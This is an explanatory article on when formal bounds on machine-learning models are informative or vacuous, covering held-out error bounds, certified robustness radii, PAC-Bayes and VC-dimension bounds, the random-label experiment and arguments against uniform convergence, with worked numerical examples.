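# When formal bounds on learned systems are informative and when they are vacuous

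## What formal bounds on learned systems are

A formal bound on a learned system is a numerical limit, proved from stated assumptions, on some measurable property of a trained machine-learning model, such as its error rate on new data, how much change in its input it tolerates, or how often it produces harmful text. A bound is called *vacuous* if it is correct but excludes nothing. For example, a proof that an error rate is at most 130% is vacuous because no error rate can exceed 100%. Valle-Pérez and Louis (2020) observe in *Generalization bounds for deep learning* that bounds on the error of deep neural networks, the kind of model behind current AI systems, are often vacuous.

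In a proof, a trained model is a fixed function that takes an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, and returns an output, such as a label or a next word. Training chooses this function by adjusting a long list of numbers, the model's parameters, until the outputs fit a set of examples, the training data. The parameters no longer change after training stops, so the model is then an ordinary mathematical function, though a very large one.

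A *loss* scores a single output against the right answer. The simplest loss is 0 for a correct answer and 1 for a wrong one, which makes the average loss an error rate. Other losses reflect how serious each mistake is. *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (Seldin, 2025) gives the example of a fire alarm in a house worth 3,000,000 Danish kroner, where calling out the fire brigade costs 2,000. The loss for a missed fire is then 1,500 times the loss for a false alarm.

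People usually care about a model's *population risk*, its expected loss on new data from a stated distribution. This cannot be computed directly because only samples from the distribution are available. The average loss on the training data is easy to compute but can be much lower than the population risk. Seldin imagines 2*n* students and the task of predicting, from a student's ID number, whether their birthday falls on an even or an odd day. A lookup table that records the answers for *n* sampled students makes no mistakes on them. It can only guess for the students missing from the table, who make up at least half of the total, so its population risk is at least ½ × ½, or 25%. The *generalization gap* is the population risk minus the average loss on the training data, here at least 25 percentage points. Adding the training loss to a bound on the gap gives a bound on the population risk.

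### Three bounds on one linear classifier

A linear classifier is small enough to work through by hand. Take one with two input coordinates, weights 1.2 and 1.6, and an offset of −1. It computes the score

$$s(x) = 1.2\,x_1 + 1.6\,x_2 - 1$$

and answers "yes" if the score is positive and "no" if it is negative. The length (norm) of its weight vector is $\sqrt{1.2^2 + 1.6^2} = \sqrt{4} = 2$.

If the input shifts by a vector $\delta x$, the offset cancels and the score changes by $w \cdot \delta x$, where $w$ is the weight vector. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, this change is at most the product of the two lengths, $2 \times \|\delta x\|$, and a shift along $w$ reaches that limit. The *Lipschitz constant* of a function is the largest factor by which it can stretch the distance between two inputs, so the Lipschitz constant of this score is 2.

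The input (0, 1) has a score of 1.6 − 1 = 0.6, so the answer is "yes" and can flip only if the score falls by 0.6. A shift of length *r* lowers the score by at most 2*r*, so any shift shorter than 0.6 / 2 = 0.3 leaves the answer unchanged. This distance of 0.3 is a *certified radius*, meaning that no smaller change to the input can change the model's answer. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) gives the general formula for a linear classifier, which is the absolute score divided by the norm of the weights. The formula is exact. In this example, moving the input by (−0.18, −0.24), a step of length 0.3, gives (−0.18, 0.76), where the score is 0.

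The radius depends on how distance is measured. If each coordinate can change by up to some amount, the divisor is the sum of the absolute weights, 2.8, and the limit drops to about 0.21 per coordinate. *Sparse Representations Improve Adversarial Robustness of Neural Network Classifiers* (2025) proves both versions in a line each. Neither version shows whether "yes" is the right answer. Brau, Piras and colleagues stress in *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026) that a certificate establishes that a prediction is stable, and that a confidently wrong model stays confidently wrong throughout the certified region.

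For correctness one needs data. Say the classifier makes 20 errors on 1,000 fresh examples, drawn independently from the distribution of interest and never used in building the classifier. The observed error rate is 2%. The true rate could be higher, if the sample happened to be an easy one, and Hoeffding's inequality (after the statistician Wassily Hoeffding) limits how likely that is. Write $R$ for the population risk, $\hat R$ for the average loss on the fresh sample and $n$ for its size. For any loss between 0 and 1 and any $\varepsilon > 0$,

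$$P(R - \hat R \ge \varepsilon) \le e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}.$$

The proof starts by multiplying the deviation $n(R - \hat R)$ by a positive number $\lambda$ and taking the exponential. Markov's inequality (a non-negative quantity exceeds a threshold with probability at most its mean divided by the threshold) then bounds the probability that $R - \hat R$ exceeds $\varepsilon$ by $e^{-\lambda n \varepsilon}$ times the mean of that exponential. Because the examples are independent, the mean is a product of *n* factors, one per example, and Hoeffding's lemma bounds each factor by $e^{\lambda^2/8}$. The resulting bound, $e^{n\lambda^2/8 - \lambda n\varepsilon}$, is smallest at $\lambda = 4\varepsilon$, where it equals $e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}$.

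To use the inequality, fix a tolerable probability of failure $\delta$, set the right-hand side equal to it and solve for $\varepsilon$. With probability at least $1 - \delta$,

$$R \le \hat R + \sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

For $\delta = 0.05$ and $n = 1{,}000$, the square-root term is $\sqrt{\ln(20)/2{,}000} \approx 0.039$, so with 95% confidence the classifier's population risk is at most about $0.020 + 0.039 = 0.059$.

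The *confidence level*, $1 - \delta$, is the probability that a statistical bound holds over the random draw of the data. The classifier's true error rate is a fixed number, so 95% confidence does not mean a 95% chance that the rate falls in a particular range. As Seldin points out, all the randomness is in the sample. If a thousand laboratories each drew their own 1,000 examples and applied the formula at 95% confidence, we would expect at most 50 of them to publish a false bound, and none of those could tell from its own data that its bound was false.

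Confidence turns out to be cheap and precision expensive. Going from 95% to 99.9% confidence moves the bound only from 5.9% to 7.9%. Getting the added term down from 3.9 points to 1 point takes about 15,000 examples. (Hoeffding's inequality also ignores the fact that errors here are rare. Seldin covers a sharper inequality, based on relative entropy, which on the same counts gives roughly 3.3%.)

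The rule depends on the sample being fresh. *When Is Accuracy Evidence?* (2026) warns that it does not automatically give a guarantee when the same sample both fits and tests the classifier. Nagarajan (2021), in *Explaining generalization in deep learning*, explains that misleading samples are rare for each fixed function, but training picks the function after the sample is drawn. Hoeffding's inequality does not rule out picking a function for which that sample is misleading, as happens with the birthday table. A test set also stops being fresh if a developer uses it to compare two methods and keep the winner. In that case, Seldin advises finding new data or correcting for the choice.

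### Averages, worst cases and confidence

Whether a bound covers the worst case or an average is separate from whether it is certain or statistical, though people often confuse the two. The 5.9% is a limit on an average over a distribution, so the classifier could still fail on every member of a group that makes up less than 5.9% of the draws. The 0.3 covers every point of a disc, including points that would never turn up by chance.

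How different the two can be depends on the number of input coordinates, *d*. Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016) proved in *Robustness of classifiers* that, to alter a linear classifier's answer, noise in a random direction must be larger than the worst-case change by a factor of the order of $\sqrt{d}$. A color photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 coordinates, so the factor is around 390. A classifier could pass any number of tests with random noise of length 10 and still fail under a well-chosen change of length 0.3. If an attacker can search just 1% of the dimensions, chosen at random, the factor falls to about 10.

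Worst-case and average guarantees can each be certain or have some probability of failing. The 0.3 follows from arithmetic on the weights and always holds, while the 5.9% comes with a δ of 5%. Randomized smoothing, the method of Cohen and colleagues, gives a worst-case guarantee that also has a δ. It certifies a radius against every change to the input within that radius, but it estimates the radius by running the model on many randomly perturbed copies of the input, so each certificate has a small, chosen probability of being wrong. An average can be known with certainty if the model accepts only a finite list of inputs with known frequencies and known right answers, because running the model on all of them gives the exact population risk.

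### Why deep networks are harder

The Hoeffding calculation did not depend on the classifier being linear, so a network with a trillion parameters that makes 20 errors on 1,000 fresh examples gets the same 5.9% bound. Bounding the population risk from the training data alone is harder. Theorists try to do it because labeled data is expensive, and developers would rather train on it than hold it out. Also, as Nagarajan puts it, a bound from held-out data doesn't explain why training worked, since it amounts to saying that the model does well on unseen data because it did well on unseen data.

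A bound computed from the training data has to account for all the functions that training could have produced. One standard bound on the generalization gap is proportional to $\sqrt{p/m}$, for *p* parameters and *m* training examples. Leaving constants aside, this is about 0.05 for the linear classifier above, which has three parameters, when it is trained on 1,000 examples. For a network with a million parameters and 50,000 training images, it is about 4.5, which is vacuous because the gap between two error rates cannot exceed 1. Modern networks usually have more parameters than training examples, and they generalize anyway.

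Multiplying the Lipschitz constants of a deep network's layers gives an upper limit on the constant of the whole network, but this product can grow quickly with depth. Twenty layers with a constant of 2 each give a product of about a million, so a score of 0.6 certifies a radius of less than one millionth. The network's real constant may be far lower, because the shift that one layer stretches most need not be the one that the next layer stretches most. Brau and colleagues describe the product as typically too pessimistic to be of practical use on a network trained in the ordinary way.

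Computing the certified radius exactly, instead of through the Lipschitz constant, is also hard. A linear classifier's boundary between "yes" and "no" is flat, so one division gives the distance to it, but a network's boundary bends through a space with thousands of dimensions. Brau and colleagues cite a proof that deciding exactly whether any change within a given distance flips the answer is NP-complete for common networks, so every known exact method can take time that grows extremely fast with the size of the network.

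A given radius also guarantees less when the input has many dimensions. Brightening every coordinate of that 224-by-224 photograph by 0.01, on a scale from 0 to 1, is hard to notice, but the change has a length of 0.01 × 388, or about 3.9, which is thirteen times the radius that seemed adequate in two dimensions.

### What a bound adds to a benchmark score, and what it costs

A benchmark score is an average over one list of test items, and by itself it applies only to that list. Hoeffding's inequality uses the same error count to bound the error rate on untested inputs. The bound has a stated probability of failure and rests on a few assumptions that a skeptic can check.

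The difference is larger when someone may be looking for the model's weak points. Cohen and colleagues recount that researchers proposed many defenses against small malicious changes to images and showed that they withstood the known attacks, but stronger attacks later defeated them. Those tests could show only that particular attacks had failed. A sound certificate rules out every attack of the kind it covers, including those not yet invented, but gives no guarantee against other kinds.

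A formal guarantee requires data, and the error rate it guarantees is higher than the observed one. The classifier with an observed error rate of 2% is guaranteed an error rate of at most 5.9%, which is not enough for a decision that requires a rate below 5%, even if the classifier's true error rate is that low. The calculation also assumes that future inputs come from the same distribution as the test examples. Seldin gives the example of a language model trained on *The Wall Street Journal*, whose accuracy can change dramatically when it is applied to Twitter, even though both are in English.

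Models with worst-case guarantees also tend to be less accurate, because developers usually have to build or modify them so that a proof is possible. In 2019, Cohen and colleagues tested classifiers on ImageNet, a standard collection of labeled photographs. The classifier they tuned for a radius of 0.5 labeled 67% of unaltered images correctly, compared with 44% for the one they tuned for a radius of 3.0.

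## Vacuous, non-vacuous, tight and informative bounds

A *vacuous* bound excludes none of the values a quantity could take, while a *non-vacuous* bound excludes at least some of them. A *tight* bound is close to the quantity's true value. An *informative* bound is enough to determine which side of a decision threshold the quantity is on, so a guaranteed error rate of at most 5.9% is good enough for some purposes and useless for others.

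The number alone shows whether a bound is vacuous. Tightness is harder to judge because nobody knows the true value, so researchers usually compare the bound with the result on a large test set. Whether a bound is informative depends on the decision it is used for, so the same bound can be informative for one user and not for another.

Published papers often blur these terms. *Prompts Generalize with Low Data* (2025) calls an error bound above 100% vacuous, but equates "non-vacuous" with "offering actual predictive power", which is a much higher standard. Valle-Pérez and Louis put two requirements under the heading "non-vacuous", that the bound is below 100% and that it is as close as possible to the true error. It helps to ask four separate questions, each usually harder to satisfy than the one before:

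1. Does the bound beat the trivial value?
2. Does it beat a guess, or the model before training?
3. Does it beat a held-out bound, meaning one computed from fresh examples that played no part in training or selecting the model?
4. Does it fall on one side of a decision threshold?

### Trivial values and baselines

An error rate has a trivial upper bound of 1, and a certified radius has a trivial lower bound of 0 because an unchanged input always gives the same answer.

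A language model gives a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), and its loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that came next. That probability can be arbitrarily close to 0, so the loss has no upper limit and, strictly, no finite bound on it is vacuous. Researchers instead use log *V* as the trivial value, which is the loss of a model that spreads its probability evenly over the *V* tokens in its vocabulary.

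*Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs* (2026) follows this convention. The trivial value is 15.6 bits for OpenAI's GPT-2 and 18.0 bits for Google's Gemma-2B, both small language models. The paper's best bound for Gemma-2B is 13.6 bits, which the paper counts as non-vacuous. A model would have a loss of 13.6 bits if it guessed evenly among about 12,400 tokens that always included the right one.

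Since log *V* is the loss of a blind guess, the first two questions have the same answer for language models, but they can have different answers for error rates. On a task with two equally common classes, an error bound of 70% is non-vacuous but worse than a coin flip. The baseline is stricter when the classes are unequal. If only 3% of inputs call for a "yes", a rule that always answers "no" is wrong 3% of the time, so an error bound of 5.9% does not show that a classifier is any better than that rule.

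Certified radii also need to be compared with a baseline, because a classifier that gives every input the same label has an infinite certified radius at every input. Researchers therefore report certified robust accuracy, the share of test inputs that a model classifies correctly with a certified radius of at least a stated size. The constant classifier's certified robust accuracy is only the share of test inputs that belong to the class it always predicts.

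The natural baseline for a fine-tuned model is the same model before fine-tuning. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Zhu, Alur and Kang, 2026) gives lower bounds on the accuracy of language models fine-tuned on tasks where a program can check the answer, such as mathematics and programming. The guaranteed accuracy exceeds the measured accuracy of the untuned models by 9–51%, so the guarantee alone shows that the training helped on new problems. The guaranteed accuracy is also within 6–11% of the tuned models' measured accuracy, which is fairly tight.

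### The held-out bound

Hoeffding's inequality gives a simple held-out bound, but for error counts there is an exact one. Each fresh example is like the flip of a biased coin that comes up "error" with probability *p*, the true error rate. The probability of seeing *k* or fewer errors in *n* examples is

$$\Pr(X \le k) = \sum_{i=0}^{k} \binom{n}{i} p^i (1-p)^{n-i}.$$

The upper limit is the largest *p* for which this probability is at least δ. Langford (2005), in *Tutorial on Practical Prediction Theory for Classification*, gives a short proof that the limit holds with probability at least 1 − δ. If the true error rate is above the limit, the probability of seeing as few errors as were observed, or fewer, was less than δ. Whatever the true rate is, error counts that low occur with probability at most δ.

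For 20 errors in 1,000 examples, the exact upper limit on the true error rate at 95% confidence is about 2.9%. From the same data, the relative-entropy inequality gave 3.3% and Hoeffding's gave 5.9%.

Langford calls the formula for this bound "essentially, perfectly tight". If the true error rate is not too small, it exceeds the bound in almost exactly a δ share of samples, so nobody can lower the bound in general without losing the promised confidence. The bound can still be far from a particular model's true error rate. Ten trials without a failure give a bound of 26%, even if the model never fails.

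When there are no failures at all, the sum has a single term, $(1-p)^n$. Setting it equal to δ and solving for *p* gives

$$p = 1 - \delta^{1/n} \le \frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{n}.$$

At 95% confidence, ln(1/δ) is ln 20, or about 3, so the upper limit is about 3/*n*. Ten thousand clean trials therefore show that the failure rate is at most about 3 in 10,000, and it takes about 3 million clean trials to show a rate of at most 1 in a million. Hoeffding's inequality gives a limit of 1.2% for the same 10,000 clean trials, about 40 times higher, and would need about 1.5 trillion trials to reach a limit of 1 in a million.

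The usual error bars have the opposite problem: they can be too narrow. Many people take the observed error rate plus or minus two standard deviations, as if the counts followed a bell curve. Langford points out that this interval has zero width when there are no errors, so ten trials without an error would seem to prove that the model never fails.

A single failure raises the limit from 3/*n* to about 4.7/*n*, and two failures raise it to 6.3/*n*. Even a model that fails once in 2 million trials, half the rate allowed by a threshold of 1 in a million, has only a 22% chance of completing 3 million trials without a failure. To be likely to pass, the developer needs either a much safer model or many more trials.

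To limit the rate from both sides, one can split the allowed failure probability, here written α, between the two ends. This is the Clopper–Pearson interval, which the statisticians of those names published in 1934. Say there are *k* failures in *n* trials. The lower limit *L* is the failure rate at which the chance of *k* or more failures is α/2, so the chance of fewer than *k* is 1 − α/2. The upper limit *U* is the rate at which the chance of *k* or fewer is α/2:

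$$\sum_{i=0}^{k-1} \binom{n}{i} L^i (1-L)^{n-i} = 1 - \frac{\alpha}{2}, \qquad \sum_{i=0}^{k} \binom{n}{i} U^i (1-U)^{n-i} = \frac{\alpha}{2}.$$

With zero failures, the lower limit is 0 and the upper limit is $1-(\alpha/2)^{1/n}$, or about 3.7/*n* at 95% confidence. The upper limit is a little larger than 3/*n* because half of α is used for the lower limit.

Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026), in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, applied this interval to the probability that a language model gives a harmful answer to one fixed prompt. At a lower temperature, which makes the model's choice of words less random, they saw no harmful answers. The lower limit was therefore 0, which is vacuous because no probability is below 0, but the upper limit from the same samples was non-vacuous.

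### Comparing training-set bounds with held-out bounds

Training-set bounds spare the developer from setting examples aside, but they are usually worse than held-out bounds.

In *How Tight Can PAC-Bayes be in the Small Data Regime?*, Foong, Bruinsma and colleagues (2021) tested training-set bounds under conditions that favored them. They used artificial tasks with 30 to 60 examples, where holding data out hurts most, and used an optimizer to tune both the learning method and the bound for those tasks. The resulting PAC-Bayes bounds, which belong to the tightest known family of training-set bounds, were competitive with a held-out bound based on relative entropy but looser than the exact binomial held-out bound.

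Some of the best published bounds for image classifiers start from a model trained on part of the training data. In *PAC-Bayes Compression Bounds So Tight That They Can Explain Generalization*, Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2022) tested such a model on the remaining training data and applied Hoeffding's inequality. The resulting bound was as tight as several of the more elaborate bounds, or tighter.

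Training-set bounds are sometimes tighter than held-out bounds. Lamb, Torr and Rudner (2026), in *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges*, studied language models that judge whether another model's answers are safe. On datasets of 792 and 1,344 examples, the training-set bound was lower by as much as 27 and 24 percentage points respectively when very little of the data was held out. Held-out bounds became tighter than training-set bounds once about 10% of the data was held out. On the largest dataset, with 300,567 examples, the two kinds of bound stayed within 3 points of each other. One judge's training-set bound on that dataset was 22.6%, close to its test error of 21.3%, but 30,000 fresh examples with the same observed error would give an exact upper limit of about 21.7%.

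This comparison does not carry over directly to certified radii, because random test inputs cannot reveal the worst case. Researchers instead compare a certified radius with the smallest change an attack has found, since the true radius must lie between the two.

### Decision thresholds

The threshold comes from outside the mathematics. It depends on how bad a failure is and on how often the system runs.

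OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) puts the company's weekly users at 1.2 billion. If each of them made one request a week, a failure rate of 3 in 10,000 would mean 360,000 failures a week. The true number could be far lower, even zero, but 10,000 trials without a failure cannot rule out 360,000. For a clinic that sends 1,000 requests a week, the same test result is consistent with an average of up to about one failure every three weeks. The clinic might accept that rate for clumsy sentences in letters but not for wrong doses.

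A limit of 1 in a million would bring OpenAI's figure down to 1,200 failures a week. To guarantee an average of at most one a week, OpenAI would need 3.6 billion clean trials, or three weeks' worth of those requests. By the 3/*n* rule, showing an average of at most one failure per period takes a clean test three times as large as the period's traffic, at any scale.

An upper limit on a system's error rate can show that the system meets a threshold, but showing that it misses one requires a lower limit. At 95% confidence, the classifier with 20 errors in 1,000 has a lower limit of about 1.3% and an upper limit of 2.9%, so the data show that it misses a threshold of 1% and meets a threshold of 5%. They don't settle whether it meets a threshold of 2%, which only more data can do.

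### Hard cases

On a task with 1,000 equally common classes, an error bound of 90% is informative, even though it looks close to vacuous. A blind guess is wrong 99.9% of the time, so the bound guarantees an accuracy at least a hundred times better than chance. Lotfi and colleagues report a similar training-set bound for ImageNet, 93.5%, down from an earlier 96.5%. They got 40.9% when they used part of the training data as a held-out set, which suggests that 93.5% is far from tight.

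A 93.5% bound on an image classifier's error is evidence that the network learned something that carries over to new images, though the bound is too weak to justify deploying the classifier. That evidence matters to theorists. In *Deep Neural Networks*, a 2017 talk, Roy argued that a theory cannot explain generalization with vacuous bounds.

A vacuous bound can still rank models correctly. Suppose three networks have error bounds of 400%, 500% and 600%, and true error rates of 5%, 8% and 12%. The bounds are vacuous, but choosing the network with the lowest bound would still give the best one. The correlation between the bounds and the true error rates is useful, but the theorem does not guarantee it, so it has to be checked by experiment.

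Such checks have had mixed results. Valle-Pérez and Louis describe a 2019 study by Jiang and colleagues, who compared over 40 measures and judged them mainly by average performance. A follow-up by Dziugaite and colleagues showed that a measure can track the true error under some changes to the training setup and fail badly under others. Some bounds based on the size of a network's weights rise as the training set grows, while the measured error falls.

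A non-vacuous bound can also rank models wrongly. On their largest dataset, Lamb and colleagues compared LoRA, a standard way of fine-tuning a large model with less compute, with heavily compressed fine-tuning. The bounds on error were 100% for all the LoRA models and between 16.9% and 22.6% for the compressed models. But the LoRA models' test error was 2.1 to 6.7 percentage points lower.

**A loose bound can be enough when the threshold is lenient.** Hoeffding's limit of 5.9% is about twice the exact limit of 2.9%. If the decision only requires an error rate below 10%, both limits lead to the same choice. If it requires a rate below 5%, the same classifier with the same 20 errors passes under the exact limit but fails under Hoeffding's.

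The reverse also happens. The judge with a bound of 22.6% and a test error of 21.3% has a tight bound, but one that cannot clear it for any job where a wrong verdict in every five is too many. (A bound can also be tight and informative about the wrong quantity, which is a separate problem.)

### What a bound is for

Valle-Pérez and Louis list seven properties that a theory predicting the error of deep networks should have. The table shows them, with a judgment of how much each matters for explaining why networks generalize and for deciding whether to release a particular model.

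| Desideratum | What it requires | For explanation | For a release decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data complexity | A higher bound on harder data, such as images with scrambled labels | Essential | Not needed |
| Training set size | The bound follows the true error as examples are added | Essential | Not needed |
| Architecture | The bound reflects differences between network designs | Essential | Not needed |
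| Optimization | The bound reflects differences between training algorithms and settings | Essential | Not needed |
| Closeness | A bound below 100% and near the true error | Helpful once the bound is non-vacuous | Close enough to settle the decision |
| Computability | Someone can calculate the bound at reasonable cost | Minor | Essential |
| Rigor | A theorem whose assumptions hold where people apply it | Important | Essential |

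The first four items are about trends across many models, while a release decision is about one model. The items still matter for other practical choices. Valle-Pérez and Louis mention the search for a good architecture, which depends most on the trend across designs, and decisions about collecting more data, which depend most on the trend with training set size.

They also suggest that a rigorous proof may be more useful for theoretical insight than in practice, where speed may matter more. That seems right for choosing an architecture, since a wrong choice can be corrected with little more than another training run, but wrong for safety decisions. Without the proof, a bound is only an estimate of the error, and the test-set average is usually a better one.

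Valle-Pérez and Louis tested their own training-set bound in over 1,000 experiments, with 19 architectures and five image datasets. They conclude that it meets the requirements on data complexity, training set size, architecture and closeness. The results on computability and rigor were promising but not conclusive, and the bound does not cover differences between optimization algorithms.

A held-out bound does better on this list. It is rigorous, takes little compute, gets close to the true error with enough data, and follows every trend because it follows the measured error. Its weakness, as Nagarajan described, is that it explains nothing. Lamb and colleagues point out that a fine-tuning change that takes a thousand bits to write down gets the same held-out bound as one that takes a million, if the resulting models make the same number of errors.

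## Why bounds based on model size exceed the trivial value

A bound computed from the training data must hold for every function that training could have chosen, and the simplest way to get such a bound is to count those functions.

### Counting the models

Suppose training picks from a finite set $H$ of functions, fixed in advance. For each function, the probability that its population risk $R$ exceeds its average loss $\hat R$ on $n$ training examples by $\varepsilon$ or more is at most $e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}$. The probability that at least one of several things happens is at most the sum of their separate probabilities, a rule called the *union bound*. So the probability that the training set is misleading about any function in $H$ is at most $|H|\,e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}$. Setting this equal to $\delta$ and solving for $\varepsilon$ shows that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, every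 function in $H$ satisfies

$$R \le \hat R + \sqrt{\frac{\ln|H| + \ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

This formula differs from the one for fresh data only in the term $\ln|H|$. Logarithms grow slowly, so choosing from a small set of functions adds little to the bound. With 1,000 examples and 95% confidence, the bound adds 3.9 percentage points to the measured error for a single function and 7.0 points for one chosen from a thousand.

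Neural networks offer far more choice. A network with 1 million parameters, each stored as a 32-bit number, has $2^{32{,}000{,}000}$ possible settings, and the natural logarithm of that number is about 22.2 million. With 60,000 training examples, the size of the MNIST collection of handwritten digits, the added term is

$$\sqrt{\frac{22{,}200{,}000}{120{,}000}} \approx 13.6.$$

This is far above 1, so the bound is vacuous. A lower confidence level would not help, because $\ln(1/\delta)$ adds only about 3 to the 22.2 million. More data would help, but bringing the term below 1 takes over 11 million examples, and bringing it down to 0.1 takes about 1.1 billion.

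For models that make no mistakes on the training data, Valle-Pérez and Louis give a version without the square root, in which the population risk is at most $(\ln|H| + \ln(1/\delta))/n$. This bound is tighter when its value is small, but here it is about 370.

### VC dimension and Rademacher complexity

The union bound counts every setting of the parameters separately, even when two settings compute nearly the same function. *VC dimension*, named after Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis, avoids this. It is the size of the largest set of inputs that a class of functions can label in every possible way. Linear classifiers with two input coordinates have a VC dimension of 3, because a line can split three well-placed points in all eight ways but cannot do the same for any four points. The resulting bound on the generalization gap is

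$$C\sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{VC}(H) + \ln(1/\delta)}{n}}$$

for some constant $C$, and it works even for infinite classes. Valle-Pérez and Louis note that, up to the constant, no bound that depends only on the class can do better.

For large networks, the VC dimension is usually far above the number of training examples. *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (Zhang, Bengio and colleagues, 2016) proved that a two-layer network with $2n + d$ weights can fit any labels on any $n$ distinct inputs with $d$ coordinates. The construction orders the inputs along one direction and gives each a hidden unit that switches on just before it. The output weights can then be set one at a time, because each new unit corrects the score at its own input without changing the earlier ones. At 784 pixels per image, a million weights can memorize arbitrary labels for almost 500,000 images,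 about eight times the size of the MNIST training set.

*Rademacher complexity* also takes the training inputs into account. Give each input $x_i$ a random label $\sigma_i$, either +1 or −1, and find the function in the class that agrees best with these labels. The complexity is the average agreement over all random labelings:

$$\hat{\mathfrak R}_n(H) = \mathbb{E}_\sigma\left[\sup_{h \in H} \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n \sigma_i h(x_i)\right].$$

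A single fixed function scores 0, since it agrees with random labels half the time. A class that can fit every labeling scores 1, which makes the bound on the gap at least 1 and therefore vacuous.

### The random-label experiment

Even if some set of weights lets a network memorize random labels, ordinary training might not find it. Zhang and colleagues tested whether it does on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes with 50,000 for training, and on ImageNet, with about 1.28 million training photographs in 1,000 classes. They replaced every training label with a random one and trained standard networks with the same settings they had used for the true labels. The table shows the results for two versions of a network design called Inception, trained without any of the usual measures against overfitting.

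| Data | Labels | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | True | 100% | 85.75% |
| CIFAR-10 | Random | 100% | 9.78% |
| ImageNet | True | 99.53% | 59.80% |
| ImageNet | Random | 95.20% | 0.11% |

Training on random labels took only a small constant factor longer. The networks also fitted CIFAR-10 when random pixels replaced the images.

On CIFAR-10 the generalization gap is about 14 points with true labels and 90 points with random ones. A bound that depends only on the network design, the training procedure, the inputs and the number of examples has the same value in both cases, because only the labels differ. It must be at least about 90 points to be true for the random labels, which makes it almost vacuous for the true ones. This includes bounds based on VC dimension or Rademacher complexity when these are computed for the whole class. It also includes bounds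 based on *uniform stability*, which measures how much the trained model's loss can change when one training example changes, because its definition does not depend on how the data are labeled.

*Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) explains why one cannot reply that training only reaches a small, simple part of the class. If the reachable part were simple, the network would have failed to fit the random labels, and the training error would have been high.

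Zhang and colleagues found that regularization, meaning techniques intended to keep networks simple, such as a penalty on large weights (weight decay), helps but does not account for the difference. With weight decay and dropout (randomly switching off units during training), the ImageNet network still fitted 91% of random labels. Trained on the true labels with no regularization, it got 59.80% of new photographs right, against 0.1% for guessing. The one exception was AlexNet, which failed to fit random labels on CIFAR-10 with weight decay.

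### Bounds based on the size of the weights

The experiment does not rule out bounds that depend on the trained weights, since these differ between the two runs. Norm-based bounds replace the number of parameters with a measure of the magnitude of the weights. They also use the *margin*, the score of the predicted class minus the score of the runner-up. Doubling the weights of the last layer doubles every score without changing any prediction, so a sensible bound has to divide the magnitude of the weights by the margin.

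Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky (2017) proved a bound of this kind in *Spectrally-normalized margin bounds for neural networks*. Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, compare it with a similar bound by Neyshabur and colleagues. In the latter, the error rate is at most the share of training examples without a correct answer by a margin of more than $\gamma$, plus a term that, leaving aside constants and logarithms, is

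$$\frac{B L\sqrt{h}}{\gamma\sqrt{n}}\;\prod_{k=1}^{L}\|W_k\|_2\;\sqrt{\sum_{k=1}^{L}\frac{\|W_k - Z_k\|_F^2}{\|W_k\|_2^2}}.$$

Here $B$ is the maximum length of an input vector, $L$ the number of layers and $h$ their width. $W_k$ holds the weights of layer $k$ after training, and $Z_k$ holds its weights before training. The spectral norm $\|W_k\|_2$ is the largest factor by which $W_k$ can stretch a vector, and the Frobenius norm $\|\cdot\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries.

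The product of spectral norms is the same pessimistic upper bound on a network's Lipschitz constant that makes certified radii tiny. If a network has five layers of width 1,024, each with a spectral norm of 3, the product is 243. With a margin of 10 and 60,000 examples, the formula comes to about 16 even before multiplying by the length of the inputs and the distance the weights have moved.

Valle-Pérez and Louis report that these bounds, unlike VC dimension, are higher for networks trained on corrupted labels. But the bounds can also increase as training data are added, even though the test error falls. Nagarajan and Kolter trained five-layer networks on MNIST training sets of different sizes, each time until 99% of the examples had a margin of at least 10. The test error fell in proportion to $n^{-0.43}$, while the bounds grew at least as fast as $n^{0.68}$. Ten times as much data therefore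 cut the error by a factor of 2.7 and raised the bounds by a factor of at least 4.8. The bounds rose because both the spectral norms and the distance from the starting weights grew with the training set. Nagarajan and Kolter used batches of one example per training step, and the bounds behaved better with larger batches.

Smaller weights do not reliably mean lower error, even in much simpler models. Zhang and colleagues fitted MNIST exactly with a kernel method, which is a linear model on transformed inputs. Preprocessing the images raised the norm of the solution from about 220 to 390 but cut the test error from 1.2% to 0.6%.

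### The argument against uniform convergence

All the bounds so far rest on *uniform convergence*: they limit the difference between population risk and training loss for every function in a class at once. The obvious improvement is to shrink the class to the functions that training really finds. Nagarajan and Kolter argue that even the smallest such class can give a vacuous bound. The argument has five steps:

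1. A uniform convergence bound can set aside one collection of unlucky training sets with a total probability of at most δ. For every remaining training set and every function in the class, the bound must be at least as large as the difference between the function's population risk and its loss on that set.
2. The smallest usable class contains only the functions that training produces from the remaining sets. If it were any smaller, the bound would not cover the trained model.
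3. In some problems, almost every training set *S* has a twin *S′* with the same probability of turning up, and the model trained on *S* gets every example in *S′* wrong.
4. The bound cannot set aside all the twins. *S* is in the unlucky collection with probability at most δ, and so is *S′*, so if δ is at most ¼, both remain at least half the time.
5. The model trained on *S* has a population risk close to 0 but a loss of 1 on *S′*. The bound therefore has to be close to 1, even if every function in the class does well on new data.

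Nagarajan and Kolter give a linear classifier for which step 3 is true. Each input has a few signal coordinates and a huge number of random noise coordinates. The signal coordinates point one way for the label +1 and the opposite way for −1, and the noise coordinates have a combined squared length of about 32. The weights start at zero, and one training step sets them to the sum of the training inputs, each multiplied by its label.

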